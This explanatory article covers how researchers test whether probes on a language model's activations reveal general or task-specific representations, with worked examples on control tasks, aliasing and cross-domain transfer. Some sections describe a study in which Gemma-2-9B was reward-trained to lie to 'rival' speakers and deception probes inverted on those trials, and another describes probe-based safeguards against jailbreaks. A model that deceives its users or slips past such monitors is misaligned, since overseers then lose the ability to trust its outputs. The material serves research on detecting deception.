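# Whether interpretability tools can verify that a model's learned representations are general rather than task-specific

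## What it means for a representation to be general

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on examples. Between input and output, it computes long lists of numbers that encode properties of the input, such as the language of a sentence, the animal in a photograph, or perhaps whether a statement is true. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies these numbers. One of its open problems is determining how widely such an encoding applies. A network that answers geography questions well may encode truth in a form that also applies to arithmetic, law and fiction, or it may have something that works only for geography. Its answers about geography would look the same in either case.

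### Basic vocabulary

A network computes in stages called layers, each of which transforms the numbers produced by the layer before it. The numbers a layer produces for a particular input are its activations. A language model is a network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It produces one list of activations per token at every layer. In Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, each list has 8,192 entries.

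Most current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer adds its result to a running total, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step for layer ℓ as

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_(ℓ−1) is the activations that enter the layer. Attn is an attention step, which brings in information from other tokens, and h′ is the total after that step. MLP is a small network that processes each token separately. A layer's output stays in the total unless a later layer cancels it, so information can remain in the activations long after the model stops using it.

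A representation is the pattern of activations by which a network encodes something about its input at a given layer. The simplest such pattern is a direction. Suppose a layer produced only two numbers per statement, (2, 1) for "Paris is the capital of France" and (−1, 0.5) for "Paris is the capital of Italy". Multiplying each pair entry by entry with the direction w = (0.6, 0.8) and adding the results gives a score of 2.0 for the true statement and −0.2 for the false one. If w separated other true and false statements in the same way, it would encode truth. Moving the activations along w changes the encoded strength of the concept. Adding 3w to the false statement's activations, for example, turns them into (0.8, 2.9) and raises the score to 2.8. Researchers call such a change an intervention when they make it during a run to test whether the output changes as predicted. Real concepts need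 not lie along a single direction, and Barez and colleagues treat the idea that they do as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

Researchers usually find a direction by fitting a linear probe, a method that Alain and Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They run labelled statements through the model, store the activations h from one layer, and fit weights W and an offset b so that ŷ = g(Wh + b) is as close as possible to the labels, where g turns a score into a probability. Fitting the probe doesn't change the model. With the direction above, an offset of zero and the usual logistic function for g, the probe gives the two Paris statements probabilities of 0.88 and 0.45 of being true.

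Probes are usually graded by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one; *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives a short proof. Suppose three true statements score 2.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and three false ones score 0.4, −0.2 and −1.1. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect, and anything below 0.5 means that false statements tend to score higher than true ones. AUROC doesn't depend on the cut-off used to classify statements. If all six scores rose by 5 on a new kind of text, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but a cut-off at zero would classify every statement as true.

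Engineers also reuse parts of a network for a second task. For example, they might take a network that sorts photographs of animals, replace its last layer, and train the new layer to sort vehicles. During this training, they can freeze the old layers, which keeps their weights fixed, or fine-tune them, which lets the weights change. If the old layers are frozen, success must come from what they already encoded and what the new layer adds. After fine-tuning, the network may have learned the needed information only from the vehicle photographs.

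A domain is a kind of input, such as geography statements or legal text, and researchers can test the same concept in different domains. A task is a mapping from inputs to required outputs. Two tasks can share the same inputs. For example, "mark this statement true or false" and "translate this statement into French" both apply to a sentence about Paris. Transfer is how well a probe, feature or layer performs on a domain or task it was not fitted on.

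### Four claims behind one word

Researchers who call a representation general can mean at least four different things. The truth of a statement serves to tell them apart.

| Claim | What it means for the truth of a statement |
|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can recover from the activations whether the statement is true. |
| Domain-general | The same pattern encodes truth in geography, in logic and in fiction. |
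| Task-general | An engineer can build a new task on the activations, such as picking out answers that need correction. |
| Used across tasks | The model's own output depends on the pattern, both when it answers questions and when it grades someone else's answers. |

Truth can be decodable in every domain without having a domain-general representation. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) sorts truths into definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. A model could use a separate code for truth in each domain. In the two-number toy layer, let geography statements have activations (1, 0) when true and (−1, 0) when false, and let logical statements have (0, 1) and (0, −1). A geography probe with direction (1, 0) separates true from false geography statements perfectly,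 but it gives every logical statement a score of zero and so does no better than guessing on them.

The toy layer also contains a direction that works in both domains, the vector (1, 1), which gives every true statement a score of 1 and every false one a score of −1. Ying and colleagues point out that in real models, too, a probe may fail to transfer because the fitting missed a domain-general direction, so the failure does not prove that no such direction exists. Good transfer does not rule out domain-specific directions alongside the general one. It is debatable whether (1, 1) counts as general, because it separates true from false by adding two unrelated codes, and a third domain might need a third number. A strict reading of "encoded in the same way" requires true and false statements to differ along one shared direction in every domain. The toy layer fails that requirement even though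 a single probe classifies all of its statements correctly.

Even if a model meets the strict requirement and has one truth direction for all domains, the representation is not thereby task-general. The truth direction provides a single number, which is enough to mark "Paris is the capital of Italy" as false. Correcting the sentence requires information about which word is wrong and what should replace it, and the truth direction contains neither. A representation can also be reused without a shared code. If an engineer trains a new classifier on a frozen layer, the classifier can combine the layer's separate codes for geography and logic and perform the new task well.

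Reuse also depends on the engineer who builds on the activations, and the model itself may not use the same pattern. Barez and colleagues point out that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later computation uses. To test for use, researchers shift the activations for a false statement to the true side and check whether the model now judges the statement true. They then make the same change while the model does another task, such as answering a question that depends on the same fact. If the output changes in the first task but not in the second, they have found the model using the representation in only one task. An intervention that has no effect is harder to interpret, because the model may carry the same information by another route.

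Philosophers disagree about whether a definition of representation should mention a task. Harding's criteria, which Yetman (2025) sets out and disputes in *Representation in large language models*, require, among other things, that the activations carry information about a property and that the system use that information to perform a given task, so the verdict holds for that task. This suits experiments, because investigators observe activations only while the system is doing something in particular. Yetman objects that a representation defined this way explains too little. A map of Toronto should help to explain how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, and a representation tied to the route from Union Station to the Eaton Centre would not. Yetman therefore requires that the information enable robust behaviour related to the feature in general, and that the internal state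 have a causal role in that behaviour. A claim of generality is closer to Yetman's version than to Harding's, which describes what a single experiment can establish.

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make a related distinction between accuracy and use. They treat these as separate criteria for counting an internal state as a belief, along with coherence and uniformity, so a probe's high accuracy is not enough by their standards either.

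### Generality as a degree over a stated range

None of these claims, except perhaps bare decodability, makes much sense without specifying a range of tasks or domains. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) defines the generality of features learned on task A as the extent to which they can be used for another task B, so generality can be measured by transfer. The paper adds that the result depends on how similar A and B are, and it treats successful transfer as evidence that the features are general "at least with respect to B". Ying and colleagues also treat generality across domains as a matter of degree, with some directions serving all domains, some serving a few, and some serving only one.

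The claim that a model "has a general representation of truth" is incomplete because it doesn't specify a layer, a set of domains or a performance threshold. Another researcher could check a more specific claim, such as "At layer 20 of this model, one direction separates true from false statements with an AUROC of at least 0.9 in each of geography, arithmetic and contract law." The threshold should apply to each domain because an average can hide a failure. A probe that reaches 0.95 in nine domains and 0.5 in a tenth has an average of 0.905, even though it does no better than chance in the tenth.

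The borders between domains are also partly a matter of choice. A probe trained on statements about capitals and tested on statements about rivers has crossed domains if the two topics count separately, but not if both count as geography. Two researchers with the same results can therefore report different degrees of generality, so a list of the tested domains is more informative than a count.

### Evidence and verification

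Yetman contrasts a system that can multiply with a table that lists every product from 1 × 1 to 12 × 12. Both correctly answer all 144 problems in the table, so a tester can tell them apart only by using a problem outside it, such as 13 × 12.

A result is evidence for generality if it is more likely when the representation is general than when it is task-specific. Verification is a higher standard that requires sufficient grounds to hold that the claim is true over its whole stated range, including cases nobody has tested. Yetman's notion of robustness also covers possible scenarios that the system never encounters. A tester can verify a claim about a small, closed range by checking every case, but a language model's domains and tasks do not form such a range.

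Testing on a random sample of cases can bound the error rate, but only for the population sampled. If 300 cases drawn at random from a range produce no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate over that range is below 1%. Nobody can draw a random sample from "all domains", because no list of them exists, and a domain usually enters a test set because a researcher happened to think of it.

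The other way to judge whether a representation is general is to examine the mechanism. A programmer can tell from the multiplying program's code, without running it, that it will handle 13 × 12. Interpretability researchers want similar grounds for claims about networks. Whether they can get them depends largely on whether their tools show how a representation arises and what the model does with it, or only provide a new kind of test case.

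The difference matters when people rely on a representation outside the conditions in which it was tested. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind that screen prompts to Gemini models for requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe scores each prompt's activations, and a score above a threshold can trigger a safeguard. This takes little extra compute, because the model computes the activations anyway. The team fitted its probes on short prompts and conversations of several turns, and kept long prompts, existing jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) and automatically generated attacks for testing. Real traffic will contain kinds of prompt that appear in neither set, and attackers will look for them. Operators also cannot always check the probe on their own data. *Relative Representations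 Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) considers monitors for private data, where collecting and validating labels may be too costly.

For foundation models, the untested range consists of tasks. Bommasani and colleagues introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) for an unfinished model that developers adapt to make many others. Customers choose such a model largely for tasks it was never trained on, some of which had not been defined when training ended.

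## What a probe's accuracy on one dataset shows

Most claims that a model represents a concept start from a probe that scores well on one dataset. A high score is good evidence that the concept is decodable for similar inputs, but weak evidence that the representation is general, because a probe can reach that score in several ways that would not carry over to another domain or task.

### How researchers fit a probe

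Suppose a researcher has stored one layer's activations for 1,000 statements about capital cities, half of them true. The activations usually come from a single token, often the last, because by then the model has processed the whole statement. Of the 1,000 statements, 700 serve for fitting and 300 stay aside for the test. The best weights w and offset b are those that minimise

−Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖²

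Here y_i is 1 if statement i is true and 0 if it is false, and p_i = g(w·h_i + b) is the probability the probe assigns to statement i being true. The sum gets smaller as the probe puts more probability on the correct labels. The last term penalises large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength λ.

Separate test statements are essential because activations have so many entries. In Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe has 8,192 weights, and with only 700 statements it can almost always reproduce any set of labels, including random ones, so its accuracy on the statements used to fit it means very little. A researcher who tries 80 layers and reports the best test score has also used the test statements for fitting, to a small extent, and needs a third set to get an unbiased score.

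A test set of this kind reveals whether a probe has memorised particular sentences, but not whether it depends on something all 1,000 statements share, such as their topic or sentence pattern. Jayabahu (2026) warns in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that when experiments split trials at random, the same prompt configurations may appear in both the training and test sets, so a good test score does not establish that the probe generalises to independent templates.

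### Control tasks

A probe is trained on labels, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned from them more than how the model encodes the concept. If the activations preserve all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this effect.

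Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word of an English text with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The activations came from ELMo, a language model of 2018. For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary and attached it to each occurrence of that word, so that "run" might count as an adjective in every sentence. ELMo cannot have learned these arbitrary tags. A probe can get them right only by recognising the word and remembering its tag. The measure they propose is

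selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real tags, but the hidden layer let the second probe memorise nearly any assignment of tags to words, so its 97.3% is poor evidence about ELMo.

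The two probes also made different mistakes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with the hidden layer often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun instead of a singular one. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe created this distinction itself by combining separate signals for "plural" and "proper noun". Shrinking the hidden layer raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to constrain such probes, did not reliably help.

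Memorisation can limit how well a probe generalises. A truth probe that has learned which city names appear mostly in true statements will do well on new statements about the same cities, but those associations won't help it classify statements about arithmetic.

In a control task, a word like "love" always has the same tag, whereas in real text it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that this makes the task rather trivial and unlike language, and that a pure memoriser solves it best. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with description length, roughly the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who has the activations. This includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a complicated probe makes the result worse.

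*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a harder problem with control labels, the random tags assigned to each word. Its method fits a prompt to the model instead of training a separate classifier. The method scored 74.48% on the control labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real tags, although other tests in the paper ranked it as the most selective method. The paper attributes this contradiction to the assumption that activations contain no information about the control labels, and that any success on them therefore comes from the probe. That assumption is wrong because activations contain the identity of the word, which is all that determines its control label.

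*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) tracked two small language models, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B, through training. On two tasks about sentence structure, selectivity was negative at every checkpoint because word identity was so easy to read from the residual stream. But selectivity rose steadily during training, so its change over training can be informative even when its level is misleading.

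Control tasks remain useful where a shortcut is likely. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) probed six models for the colours of objects. In every model, probes with a hidden layer placed the right colour among their top ten guesses at least 82% of the time. The control probes did as well or better, so without them the paper would have reported six false positives. The dataset had only about eight colours, so a probe could fill its ten guesses with colour words without using any information about the object.

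The control labels also have to match the shortcut researchers suspect, which may not be word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) fits probes to predict which states from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by reading only a state's position in the chain. The paper therefore uses a control that shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC difference of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, which position alone cannot explain.

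Some researchers argue that they don't need a control. According to *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which studies how models count the letters in a word, a probe that reads only token identity has no basis for the task. That seems right only if the test words are absent from the probe's training data, because each word has a fixed letter count that the probe could memorise.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

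Another comparison keeps the real labels but trains the probe on a network with random weights. If the probe does as well there, its accuracy cannot be attributed to what the original network learned. Hewitt and Liang also ran this test, using a randomly weighted network on top of ELMo's word embeddings (the vectors that represent words before the model takes context into account). The table gives their part-of-speech results, with accuracy in percent and selectivity in points.

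| Activations from | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Hidden-layer probe: accuracy | Hidden-layer probe: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The linear probe was only 0.3 points more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained network, and the hidden-layer probe was slightly less accurate. The selectivity figures suggest that the second layer had still learned something about parts of speech, which accuracy alone would not show. Probes on the untrained network could rely on word identity, which was harder to extract from ELMo's second layer, so probes on that layer must have used other information to reach similar accuracy.

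*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) tested whether the activations of a network that builds molecules step by step encode properties such as drug-likeness. A probe scored 0.586 for drug-likeness on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained one, and the untrained network was marginally better for molecular size and weight. The probes therefore gave no evidence that training had taught the network these properties. Training had clearly changed the network, since only the trained version could generate good molecules, but the probes did not detect that change. They recovered properties that the architecture and the description of the atoms already made available.

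A single random network may score unusually high or low, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats the comparison as a statistical test. It compares BERT, an early transformer language model, with 100 copies that keep the trained word embeddings but have random weights in their transformer blocks. In one task, the probes read spatial information. The random blocks degraded this information, and a linear probe at the last layer explained about 38% of the variance. The trained blocks slightly improved it, and the gap between trained and random blocks in the final layers was about 25 on a standardised scale. This is strong evidence that the trained blocks learned something, but a task-specific encoding would pass the test as easily as a general one.

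### Decodable properties that the task does not need

Even if a probe passes all these controls, the property it decodes may be irrelevant to the task the network was trained on. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) tested this by making a property useless during training and then looking for it in the activations.

One experiment used networks trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. One set of networks learned only from those pairs in a large dataset in which both sentences had a main verb in the past tense, so tense could not help to sort them. A second set learned from an equally large sample of the full dataset. Probes were then fitted to the frozen networks to tell past from present tense on separate sentences. No verb in the probes' test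 sentences had appeared in their fitting sentences, so the probes could not succeed by memorising verbs.

Probing accuracy hardly depended on whether the training task could make use of the property being probed. For one type of network, a probe for tense reached 82.93% when the training data contained both tenses and 82.79% when it contained only the past, where chance was 50%. Results were similar for probes of whether the subject was singular or plural (79.53% and 78.81%) and whether the object was (76.11% and 75.48%).

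Much of the information came from the word embeddings, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.48% to 61.4% in the same type of network trained on the full dataset. Accuracy was still above chance, and again it differed little depending on whether tense had varied in training (63.75% against 63.07%).

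An artificial task makes it clear what information the network needed. The network received two strings of the letters a and b and had to decide whether they began with the same letter. In half of the strings, the researchers inserted a c at a random position after the first letter, so it carried no information about the answer. Probes could still detect the c well above chance. Networks with smaller activations retained less information about it, which suggests that spare capacity lets irrelevant information survive.

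Ravichander and colleagues call such properties incidentally encoded. They studied recurrent networks and simple sums of word vectors and left transformers to later work, so the percentages do not describe current language models. But whatever the architecture, a probe can find tense in a network that does not need it, so a high score is not evidence that the network's computation depends on the property, in this task or any other. An engineer could still build a tense classifier on the frozen activations, however the information got there.

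### Exclusive-or features

Models may incidentally encode much more than tense or a stray letter. The exclusive-or of two properties is true when exactly one of them is true, as in "either the statement is true or it is about law, but not both." A model has no obvious reason to track such a combination, yet Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, recounts Marks's 2024 observation that directions for the exclusive-or of two features are common in language models. Marks argued that this should make linear probes fail outside the data they were fitted on.

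Suppose a layer encodes truth along one direction, with activation +s for true statements and −s for false ones. It also encodes the exclusive-or of "true" and "about law" along a second direction, at right angles to the first, with strength t. A researcher fits a probe on geography statements only. None of them is about law, so the exclusive-or is true exactly when the statement is true, and both directions predict the label perfectly. The probe's penalty on large weights makes it use both directions in proportion to their strength, which gives w = (s, t). True geography statements then score s² + t², and false ones score −(s² + t²).

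The exclusive-or changes sign on law statements. A true law statement has activations (+s, −t) and scores s² − t², while a false one scores t² − s². If the two directions are equally strong, every law statement scores zero and the probe is at chance. If s = 2 and t = 1, true law statements score 3 and false ones score −3, so the probe still separates them, but by a smaller margin than on geography statements. If s = 1 and t = 2, the scores change sign and the probe ranks every false law statement above every true one. The probe's accuracy on held-out geography statements is 100% in all three cases.

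Ordinary precautions don't remove this failure. A researcher can balance a dataset so that no city name appears more often in true statements than in false ones. But the exclusive-or of truth and another property matches the truth label whenever that property is constant, and many properties are constant in any dataset.

Some probes transfer, which would hardly ever happen if strong exclusive-or directions were everywhere. Newgas offers an explanation from a toy one-layer network that learned to compute, for each pair of its 100 inputs, whether both were on. Its neurons responded to the inputs in a mixture of ways, and a linear readout could also combine their responses into other logical functions, including the exclusive-or. But reading out the exclusive-or took much larger weights. The squares of the weights Newgas gives for the groups of neurons sum to about 267 for the exclusive-or and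 46 for a single input. A penalty on squared weights will therefore push a probe towards the plain feature.

In the notation above, s is larger than t, which would explain why some probes transfer with some loss and why the exclusive-or is decodable at all. Newgas found a similar pattern of readouts when the first layer kept its random initial weights, so training need not have produced the feature for a purpose. The evidence comes from a very small network and an approximate analysis, and Newgas notes that a different penalty can sometimes reverse the preference.

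Some exclusive-ors are also useful to a model, so it may represent them strongly. For example, the truth of "Paris is not the capital of Italy" is the exclusive-or of whether the sentence is true without "not" and whether "not" is present. Researchers therefore have to measure the relative strength of two directions case by case, on data where the second property varies.

### Aliasing

The exclusive-or argument is one case of a wider problem. If two candidate labels agree on every example used to fit the probe, the data can't determine which of them the probe has learned. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing and studies it in a game where the two labels can be made to differ at will.

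The prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A speaker then introduces themselves as an ally or a rival and asks for the flag. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, using a code that changes on every trial (say, L for 0 and K for 1), so the letter alone reveals neither the bit nor the intended answer.

| Speaker | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
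|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

A natural way to build a lie detector is to fit a truth probe on the ally trials, where the model answers honestly, and then apply it to the rival trials. Jayabahu gives a four-premise argument against taking the result at face value.

1. On every ally trial, the secret bit and the prescribed answer are the same.
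2. The fitting procedure receives only activations and labels. Fitting a "truth probe" and fitting a "prescribed-answer probe" on ally trials are therefore the same computation, and they yield the same probe with the same scores.
3. On every rival trial, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the secret bit.
4. Swapping the two labels while keeping the scores turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, because every pair that was in the right order is now in the wrong one.

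On rival trials, the true answer and the prescribed answer are opposite, so the probe's AUROCs for the two always sum to one. For example, two rival trials with bit 1 might score 0.1 and 0.3, and two with bit 0 might score 0.2 and 0.9. There are four ways to pair a bit-1 trial with a bit-0 trial, and the bit-1 trial scores higher in only one of them. The AUROC is therefore 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

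"The truth probe fell below chance" and "the prescribed-answer probe stayed above chance" therefore describe the same result. Researchers have tended to consider only the alarming interpretation, that the model has hidden or stopped representing the truth. Jayabahu cites two other groups that report below-chance averages for deception probes, 0.376 and 0.374, but does not claim that aliasing caused either. The argument also does not establish which label a given probe follows.

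To test whether a model's activations still encode the truth when it lies, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, with rewards for honest answers to allies and false answers to rivals. The trained model lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. At the final layer, a probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, averaged over three training runs, which means it ranked almost every pair in the wrong order. A probe fitted on ally and rival trials together, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the bit was still perfectly decodable at that layer.

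The mixed probe has to rank both ally and rival trials correctly, so it is not just the ally-fitted probe with its sign reversed. The secret bit is the exclusive-or of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role, so no linear combination of those two can recover it. In four of the reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the mixed and ally-fitted directions at the final layer was 0.53 to 0.59. Ally-fitted probes do not always invert. In two other models, which had learned to give rivals the same answer regardless of the bit, they scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth.

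Mixed fitting used about 700 examples and ally fitting used about 350. Jayabahu did not compare them using equal amounts of data, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Mixed fitting also requires labelled examples of deception, which nobody has for a model whose deception has not been discovered.

A larger concern is that the mixed probe may be reading a copy of the input that has survived to the last layer, since the prompt states the bit. Jayabahu tested a version in which the model had to infer the bit from a comparison, such as whether one queue held fewer items than another. When Gemma-2-9B was instructed to deceive, the mixed probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later reached 1.000, whereas it could read a stated bit by layer 4. This delay is evidence against simple copying of a prompt token. A probe fitted on two of the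 four question templates also recovered the bit on the other two, with an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28. But the other two templates required the same kind of comparison, and no model tested on this version deceived reliably, so the main result has not been shown for inferred facts.

A probe's ability to decode information from a model's activations does not prove that the model uses that information. Adding the mixed probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful at the strengths tested, although this failed intervention does not rule out that the model uses the information.

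### Frozen and refitted probes

To compare models or prompts, a researcher can fit a new probe for each condition, or fit one probe and apply it unchanged to all of them. Jayabahu did both with Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu fitted the single probe on one wording and used the other 14 for the comparison.

On rival trials, the refitted probes' AUROCs for truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. Without the frozen probe for comparison, the lowest refitted scores would suggest that some wordings reverse the model's representation of truth. For the wording with the largest gap, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, although both classified every held-out ally trial correctly. Two directions can therefore be equally accurate on the kind of data used for fitting and give nearly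 opposite rankings on other data.

The model's weights were the same throughout, and its behaviour doesn't explain the spread in probe scores. With two of the wordings, the model lied on almost the same share of rival trials (80.3% and 80.5%), but their refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080. Most of the apparent change in the representation came from fitting the probes.

A frozen probe can fail on a new condition even when the information is still decodable. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes fitted on stated bits to inferred bits in the reward-trained Gemma model, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on inferred bits reached 1.000 by layer 24. From the frozen result alone, a researcher might have concluded that the inferred bit was absent. Refitting a probe tests whether the information is decodable in the new condition, whereas a frozen probe tests whether it can still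 be decoded along the old direction. If the frozen probe fails, the fitting may have missed a direction that works in both conditions, as Ying and colleagues warned.

### How much disagreement a dataset needs

In most datasets two candidate labels agree often without agreeing always. Some deception probes learn to tell an honest instruction from a deceptive one, in the hope that they will detect lying. The labels "the instruction was deceptive" and "the model lied" differ whenever the model disobeys. If both instructions occur equally often on trials where the deceptive one calls for a lie, Jayabahu shows that the rate of agreement is

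γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

where each d is the share of trials on which the model lies under that instruction. Gemma-2-9B never lied under the honest instruction and always lied under the standard deceptive one, so γ was 1. Under a milder instruction it lied on 89% of trials, which gives γ = 0.945.

Only trials on which the two labels differ can separate them. To expect 25 such trials, a researcher needs 100 trials in total at γ = 0.75, 500 at 0.95 and 2,500 at 0.99. At γ = 1 the labels never differ, so the researcher has to construct cases in which they do. A researcher can calculate γ from two behavioural rates without access to activations, but according to Jayabahu none of the four most closely related protocols reports both rates.

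## Testing a probe in a domain it was not trained on

A researcher can test whether a probe works outside its own dataset by fitting it on one kind of input, freezing its weights, and scoring it on labelled inputs of another kind. For example, a truth probe fitted on statements about geography might be tested on statements about law. This test can catch failures that a random split of the geography data can't, including those due to aliasing. The probe's success depends largely on the angle between the concept's directions in the two domains. Under simple assumptions, the error rate can be calculated from that angle.

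### Cross-condition generalization

Neuroscientists developed a systematic version of the test for brain recordings. In *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) recorded 1,378 neurons in two monkeys that had to respond to one of four images by releasing a button or holding it down. The correct response to each image and its reward depended on which of two rule sets applied, which made eight conditions in total. The rule sets switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials. Nothing on the screen indicated the current rule set, so the monkeys had to infer it from recent trials.

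The ordinary way to test whether the neurons encode the rule set is to fit a linear probe on trials from all eight conditions and score it on other trials from those conditions. Bernardi and colleagues also fitted the probe on only some of the conditions and scored it on the rest, for example by fitting on rewarded trials and testing on unrewarded ones. They averaged the accuracy over all the ways of choosing the conditions and called this average cross-condition generalization performance.

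The two tests can disagree when each condition has its own code, as in the earlier toy layer with separate codes for truth in geography and logic. A probe fitted on both domains classifies every statement correctly, but a probe fitted only on geography performs at chance on logic statements.

Similarly, in the monkeys, a probe on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex identified the rule set with an accuracy of about 0.9 just after an image appeared, but its cross-condition performance was at chance. In the anterior cingulate cortex, just before the image appeared, ordinary accuracy was also about 0.9 but cross-condition performance was about 0.8, a difference that ordinary accuracy alone would not have revealed.

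Bernardi and colleagues found the same pattern in a small artificial network. They trained it on images of handwritten digits from 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even and whether it was greater than 4. Eight digits can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, and linear probes on the second hidden layer could learn nearly all of these divisions, with an average accuracy of 0.96. A probe for an arbitrary group such as 1, 2, 5 and 8 would therefore almost certainly have succeeded. But cross-condition performance was significantly above chance for only two divisions, parity and size, which the network had learned to report.

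In these experiments, the test conditions were new only to the probe. The network had seen all eight digits in training, and the monkeys had practised under both rule sets. Similarly, a language model has almost certainly read plenty of legal text before a truth probe trained on geography is tested on law. If the probe works, that is evidence that the model encodes truth in a similar way in two domains it already knows, but weaker evidence about a domain missing from its training.

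A probe's accuracy in a new domain can also change while its accuracy in the training domain stays the same. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* followed neurons as animals learned a task with several sets of stimuli. Probes for shape were about as accurate after learning as before when tested on the set they were trained on, but their accuracy on other sets rose. The correlation between the neurons' shape preferences in different sets rose from 0.15 to 0.48.

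Bernardi and colleagues also compared these measures with the monkeys' behaviour. On trials where the monkeys made mistakes, cross-condition performance for the rule set was lower by 0.107 in the hippocampus and by about 0.07 in each of the other two areas. Ordinary decoding accuracy fell by 0.05 to 0.07 on average, which was not significant, but the uncertainty was much larger. The data therefore don't establish that mistakes affect cross-condition performance more than ordinary decoding accuracy.

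### The abstraction score

A cross-condition test gives an accuracy, which depends on noise as well as on how the concept is encoded. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, use a measure of the encoding alone. Suppose a network sees pictures of red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average activations for red circles from those for red squares gives the shape direction among red objects, u_red. The same subtraction among blue objects gives u_blue. The abstraction score is the cosine similarity of the two:

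α = (u_red · u_blue) / (‖u_red‖ ‖u_blue‖)

Here ‖u‖ is the length of u. The score is 1 if the directions are the same, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they are opposite. Neuroscientists call essentially the same quantity the parallelism score.

For a worked case, take a layer with three numbers, one for shape, one for colour, and one for the exclusive-or combination of the two. Its average activations are:

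| Object | Shape | Colour | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Red circle | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Blue square | 2 | −3 | −1 |
| Blue circle | −2 | −3 | 1 |

Subtracting circles from squares gives u_red = (4, 0, 2) and u_blue = (4, 0, −2). Their product is 16 − 4 = 12 and each has length √20, so α = 12/20 = 0.6. Colour cancels out in both subtractions, so α would be the same however strongly the layer encoded it. Only the third number pulls the two directions apart. It plays the same part as the exclusive-or of truth and "about law" in the earlier example of a geography probe. If ν is the squared strength of the combination divided by the squared strength of shape, then

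α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν)

In the table, ν is 1/4. At ν = 1 the directions are at right angles, and beyond that α is negative.

Strictly, a representation is domain-general only if it scores 1 for every pair of domains. Yang and colleagues prove that a score of 1 also matches a formal definition from work on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions. The definition lets the two directions differ in length but not in sign. At α = −1 they lie on the same line, but squares and circles have swapped ends, so a probe fitted on red objects would label blue squares as circles and blue circles as squares.

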